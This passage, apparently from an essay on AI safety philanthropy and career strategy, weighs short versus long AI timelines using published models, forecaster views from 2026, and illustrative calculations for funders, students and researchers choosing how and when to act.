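Cook hoped to publish an updated version that assumed less money and shorter timelines, but nobody appears to have done so. The closest recent work, Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), models one company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and paying customers during an 18-month takeoff period. If the extra computing power for safety comes from customers, safety should get more relative to customers early in the period than later. This is because knowledge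 gained early reduces every later danger, while customers get more value from computing power as the models improve.

This early safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another. Gan stresses that these figures follow from assumed risks and aren't forecasts.

In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, but safety knowledge depends on the share of it devoted to safety, not the amount, so waiting for the total to grow has no benefit. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a larger sum buys more research regardless of what the rest of the AI industry does. If safety has to keep pace with capabilities, Gan's assumption is closer to the truth, and growth in a donor's savings is worth less.

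*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines (2026)* compares early and late pauses in AI development that shift computing power into safety research. Pausing later is better only if stronger models make the research more productive and knowledge gained early would have faded. A tripling of safety research productivity over the period doesn't by itself change the best starting date.

How quickly knowledge goes out of date also affects when a donor should fund research. Results from routine tests of current models don't stay useful for long, which strengthens the earlier case for postponing that work. A general method for checking AI research might stay useful for much longer, so there is less reason to wait. Donors also have a further reason to wait, because money, unlike a pause, can earn a return before it is spent.

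Donors are now arguing about this without a formal model. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replies to MacAskill's suggestion that donors could save their money to spend on AI systems once those systems fully replace human labour. It warns that giving advanced AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment would amount to letting it take over. It also argues that donating now creates more opportunities to donate over the next one to five years.

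Much of this disagreement is about the spending exponent at the end. Cook and Corlouer assumed that doubling last-minute research spending would produce only about 3.5% more research. If donors can buy as much good AI labour as they can afford, the exponent could be close to 1 and saving looks far better. But they would still depend on companies selling them access, and would need enough time to use the labour before the important decisions are made.

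*we need unhobbled donors* gives a different reason to hurry. It expects a large amount of new philanthropic money to arrive slowly and unevenly, and urges individual donors to give before it does, especially to neglected projects that the largest funders won't start. In terms of the earlier calculation, it forecasts that G for money will soon be high. Suppose a donor's savings grow by 30% over three years while the field's money triples. At k = 1, giving her savings then does only 0.43 times as much good as giving them at the start. If she instead gives now to start an organisation that the new money later expands, her donation might do more good because of that money, provided the expansion wouldn't have happened without her.

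## Deciding for a given person, funder or project

Two donors with the same forecast can sensibly plan for transformative AI arriving in different decades if one wants to prevent a takeover and the other wants to improve a future without one. In a January 2026 analysis for Forethought, Taylor and MacAskill conclude that work on takeover risk probably has the highest leverage if transformative AI is two to ten years away, which means early 2028 to early 2036. Direct work is best near the start of that range and funding near the end. They think work on improving a future without takeover probably has the highest leverage if AI is more than ten years away.

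### Why the goals favour different dates

Taylor and MacAskill think that preventing an AI takeover saves the most value on medium timelines, but that people can probably reduce the risk of takeover by more on short ones. On their figures, someone who could lower the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should focus on the 2027 scenario only if she could lower it by at least about 1.3 to 1.5 points there.

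They find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet this condition. They are less convinced about funders. Funders would find it hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully by the end of 2027, because there is so little time to start projects and train staff. A later date lets them scale up gradually.

Trajectory impact depends on humanity avoiding takeover, which Taylor and MacAskill expect to become more likely over time as safety work and general knowledge accumulate. The best counterargument they found is that today's AI systems learn from human writing, which may make it easier to give them human values than if developers had trained them from scratch to win strategy games. If transformative AI arrives soon, it will probably be this kind of system.

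They couldn't tell whether the improvement people can achieve gets larger or smaller with time, so their verdict depends on the odds of survival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of avoiding takeover is 75% in the 2035 scenario and 85% in the 2045 one. If a person could achieve the same improvement in both, trajectory leverage would be 13% higher in 2045, but a 12% fall in what they can achieve would cancel that gain. If MacAskill's odds of a shift towards China are right, someone whose influence is entirely American could lose more than a third of it between 2035 and 2045, so 2035 may be the better target for her. The case for 2045 is stronger for ideas that officials in any country could use.

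### What a future without takeover is worth

Taylor and MacAskill assume that nearly all the expected value of the future lies in outcomes close to the best possible. They separately estimated the chance that humanity clears each of four obstacles to such an outcome, given no takeover and that it has cleared the obstacles higher in the table.

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027, 2035, 2045 | MacAskill: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
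| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| Empowering people with good enough values | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16.0%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or of bargaining between values | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as published | 0.21, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.043 |

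Extreme concentration means fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Values are good enough if careful reflection would lead the people who hold them to the best outcomes. A fifth factor is the chance of a near-best future once everything else has gone right. Taylor and MacAskill set it to 1 because they had no strong view on how it changes with time.

Multiplying Taylor's factors for 2035 gives 0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.27. For 2045, her factors multiply to 0.157 and MacAskill's to 0.042, but the published totals are 0.14 and 0.043. Forethought uses the published totals to conclude that effort aimed at 2045 has to cut takeover risk by 58 to 93% more than effort aimed at 2035 to do as much good. Recalculating from the factors gives 62 to 75%.

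China is the main reason for the low values in 2045. Taylor puts its chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else, at 10% on short timelines, 30% on medium ones and 50% on long ones. If China gained that advantage, she thinks extreme concentration of power would be about 50% likely. If the United States gained it instead, she puts the risk at 22%, 10% and 7% on short, medium and long timelines. One reader objected that the note hardly explains why the United States should lose its lead. Forethought's reasons are that China may learn to make advanced chips and may be better at expanding industrial production quickly.

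Most of the difference between dates comes from the third and fourth rows, on values and reflection. If those rows were the same in every scenario, the future would be worth only 4 to 6% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and 8 to 10% more than in the 2045 one. Taylor calls her numbers in both rows illegible guesses, and MacAskill felt particularly unsure about the fourth. They warn that the same exercise on another day could reverse the ranking, and given this uncertainty, that warning should be taken literally.

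Given the 58 to 93% range, a grant's results would have to compound quickly. If the field grows at 25% a year and the crowding exponent, k, is 1, they would have to grow by 31 to 34% a year between 2035 and 2045. At k = 0.5, they would have to grow by 17 to 19%. The line of trainees in the earlier example grew at 14%, too slowly in either case. If the two uncertain rows didn't vary, about 26% would be enough at k = 1. For trajectory impact, the invented survival odds lower the required growth to 23%.

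The size of the estimates also matters when choosing between the two goals. MacAskill's are roughly a quarter of Taylor's. In the 2035 scenario, with a 75% chance of avoiding takeover, raising the chance of a near-best future by one percentage point is worth about 3 times as much as lowering takeover risk by one point on Taylor's estimates, and 11 times as much on MacAskill's. For someone who shares MacAskill's pessimism about values, trajectory work is the better choice even if each point is several times harder to gain.

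### What forecasters expected in late 2026

Some prominent AI timelines became much shorter in November 2026. Four researchers from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there was already very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

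Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Such AI would come close to fully automating AI research. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

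The same group had shortened its forecasts much more slowly earlier in the year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The METR report was the largest reason for the jump in November. The group's simpler extrapolations mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but several of them use Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

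The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or has no fallback in case AI takes longer. Two founders of DeepMind expect AGI a little later. Demis Hassabis expects it within two to three years, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Inc. Russia reports that Shane Legg has raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

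Larger groups of experts give much later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median answer was 2050, according to Lee (2026), *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*.

In a December 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, described in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2098. The sample probably has too few researchers from the leading companies.

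Recent experience counts against the forecasts of slow progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

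But Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the fast forecasts rely on tidy benchmark tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than those forecasts implied.

It makes sense to check whether this dispute changes a decision before trying to settle it. The examples of the funder and the senior researcher below use three sets of probabilities for the 2027, 2035 and 2045 scenarios. The fast forecast is 55%, 35% and 10%, close to the view of Lifland and colleagues. The broad forecast is 20%, 30% and 50%, as used earlier for Ord. The slow forecast is 5%, 20% and 75%, closer to the expert surveys. A successful campaign to pause AI development would move probability from the 2027 scenario to the later ones.

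### How good a slow project has to be

Ord judges slow projects by how likely they are to finish too late. He thinks a book needs about five years to have a real effect and gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have if it were certain to get those five years. When someone's best option before considering timelines would take five to ten years to have an effect, he guesses it is still their best about half the time once timelines are considered. But the 80% doesn't account for early work being more neglected, which he says can outweigh the risk of being late.

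Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research, replied that most people should still focus on short timelines. He added to the familiar arguments, that short timelines are more neglected, more dangerous and easier to predict, by saying that people work better on a problem that feels close. He put the chance of AI research being fully automated within two and a half years at 25%. He also expected work aimed at short timelines to be more useful if timelines turn out to be long than work aimed at long timelines would be if they turn out to be short. He was most sympathetic to the objection that much of the work should go to improving the future, and that longer timelines may offer more leverage for doing so. He disagreed with both parts, but wasn't confident.

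The danger of early arrival favours focusing on short timelines for some people but not others, depending on how likely they think catastrophe is. Delaney points out that someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely should expect much of the danger to come from unusually early AI. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may believe extra work could prevent it only if timelines are long.

Ord's test can be extended to include these points. Let p be the chance that a slow project finishes too late, and t the fraction of a quick project's value that remains if AI arrives later. Suppose the quick project does three times as much good if AI arrives early, the weight Multiplier used for the years before 2029. To match it, the slow project has to be

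3p / (1 − p) + t

times as good, where 1 is the good the quick project would do later if all its value carried over. With Ord's p of 0.2, the answer is 0.75 if nothing carries over and 1.75 if everything does. With a p of 0.5, Greenblatt's chance of full automation within five years, it is between 3 and 4. The dispute over how well short-term work carries over could therefore decide the matter for Ord, but it makes much less difference for Greenblatt.

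### A funder choosing between training and research

Suppose a funder has $1 million to spend in 2027. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The money can pay for either five researcher-years of work on takeover risk or a programme that trains 20 newcomers, half of whom would not otherwise have entered the field. In the first year, each newcomer does a quarter as much useful work as an experienced researcher.

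The research loses 8% of its usefulness a year, consistent with the earlier estimate from two lines of work. The newcomers leave and train others as in the earlier example with a three-year delay, so ten of them lead to 9 people by the end of 2027, 20 by 2035 and 78 by 2045. The field grows by 25% a year, and k is 1. One year of findings that are still fully useful counts as much as one experienced researcher available at the time.

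After adjusting for crowding, the research is worth 5 units in the 2027 scenario, 0.43 in the 2035 scenario and 0.02 in the 2045 scenario. The programme is worth 2.3, 3.4 and 1.4 units in the same scenarios. Its leverage is highest in the middle scenario, as Forethought expects for funders. Multiplying each value by the probability of its scenario and adding the results gives the expected good of each option.

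| Forecast | Research | Training | Extra people needed for training to match research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 2.9 | 2.6 | 11 |
| Broad | 1.1 | 2.2 | 5 |
| Slow | 0.35 | 1.8 | 2 |

The number of people the programme adds to the field is the input most likely to reverse the answer. On the broad forecast, training is the better choice if more than about a quarter of the 20 trainees would otherwise have stayed out of the field. On the fast forecast, the share has to be above 57%. A funder should therefore ask a programme what happened to the applicants it narrowly rejected.

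Research has only a small lead on the fast forecast. It stays just ahead, at 2.9 to 2.8, when Taylor's values for the future are included, but training leads by 3.2 to 3.0 with MacAskill's. At k = 0.5, training is clearly ahead even on the fast forecast.

These figures leave out the cost of employing the people the programme leads to. At $200,000 each, the 20 people in 2035 would cost $4 million a year. If other funders would otherwise have spent that money on equally good researchers, the programme adds much less than the table suggests.

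### A student choosing between a doctorate and a job

Multiplier works through a similar choice between a policy job and a two-year master's degree that starts in January 2027. The student has no impact while studying, then 40% more impact each year until the end of 2036 than she would have had without the degree. If AI arrives at the end of 2033, the two options have equal impact, because she works either seven years without the degree or five years at 1.4 times the impact with it.

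The degree is the better choice if we replace the single date with Greenblatt's spread of important decisions over time. She would miss the 15% of importance that falls before 2029, but the degree would increase her impact by 40% between 2029 and 2036, when 45% of the importance falls, for a gain of 18%. But if work before 2029 has three times the leverage, the job is better, and the degree would have to double her impact to break even.

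A doctorate takes longer, but the student can do useful research along the way. Suppose she starts in January 2027 and finishes at the end of 2031. While studying, she does 40% as much good each year as she would in a safety research job, and afterwards she does 1.5 times as much. These numbers are illustrative too. The next table gives the value of the doctorate relative to the job, with and without Multiplier's leverage weights (3 before 2029, 1 until 2036, then one third). The middle row uses Greenblatt's spread, and the other two use invented spreads.

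| Share of importance before 2029, in 2029–2032, in 2033–2036 and later | Without weights | With weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 45%, 25%, 15%, 15% | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 15%, 25%, 20%, 40% | 1.13 | 0.82 |
| 5%, 10%, 15%, 70% | 1.36 | 1.11 |

The job is clearly better in the top row and the doctorate in the bottom one. In the middle row, the answer depends on Multiplier's very rough leverage weights. It also depends on how much useful safety research the student does during the doctorate, which she has more control over. With the weights applied, the doctorate is better in the middle row if she does at least 69% as much as she would in the job. A supervisor who already works on AI safety could make that possible, while a programme with two years of unrelated coursework would probably rule it out.

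She also doesn't have to commit to five years. If AI progress speeds up in 2027, she can leave for a job, though she will have lost some time. Multiplier similarly describes a master's as fairly flexible because it is still useful if AI doesn't arrive early.

### A senior researcher choosing between mentoring and direct work

An experienced researcher can spend 2027 on her own research or on training newcomers. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a year of her research is worth 1 unit if AI research becomes fully automated at the end of 2027. If she mentors instead, she adds two people to the field. In the first year, each does a tenth as much research as she would. By 2035 and 2045, the people who are in the field because of them are each half as productive as she is. Growth, losses and crowding are the same as in the funder's case.

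| Forecast | Research | Mentoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Broad | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Slow | 0.07 | 0.18 |

On the fast forecast, her research is worth two and a half times as much as mentoring, which fits Forethought's advice for experienced people who can start immediately. On the slow forecast, mentoring is worth about two and a half times as much as her research. On the broad forecast, the difference between the two is far smaller than the error in any of the inputs.

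The amount of research done during the training could reverse the answer. The example assumes that her two trainees together produce about a fifth of what she would have produced alone. If they work on her project and she keeps contributing to it, the loss could be much smaller. Mentoring is the better choice under the broad forecast if the three of them produce at least 28% of what she would have produced alone that year, and under the fast forecast if they produce at least 82%. A project with many separate experiments may reach 82%, but one that depends on her judgement at every step probably won't.

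If she expects to do both within two years, she mainly has to decide which to do first. Delaying the mentoring until 2028 loses about 12% of its later benefits, because the line of trainees grows by 14% a year. If she delays the research instead, it can't help at all in the 2027 scenario. Doing the research first is therefore better on all three forecasts, though only slightly on the slow one, where the two-year totals are 0.22 and 0.20. She should agree a start date with her trainees now, so that she doesn't keep putting them off.
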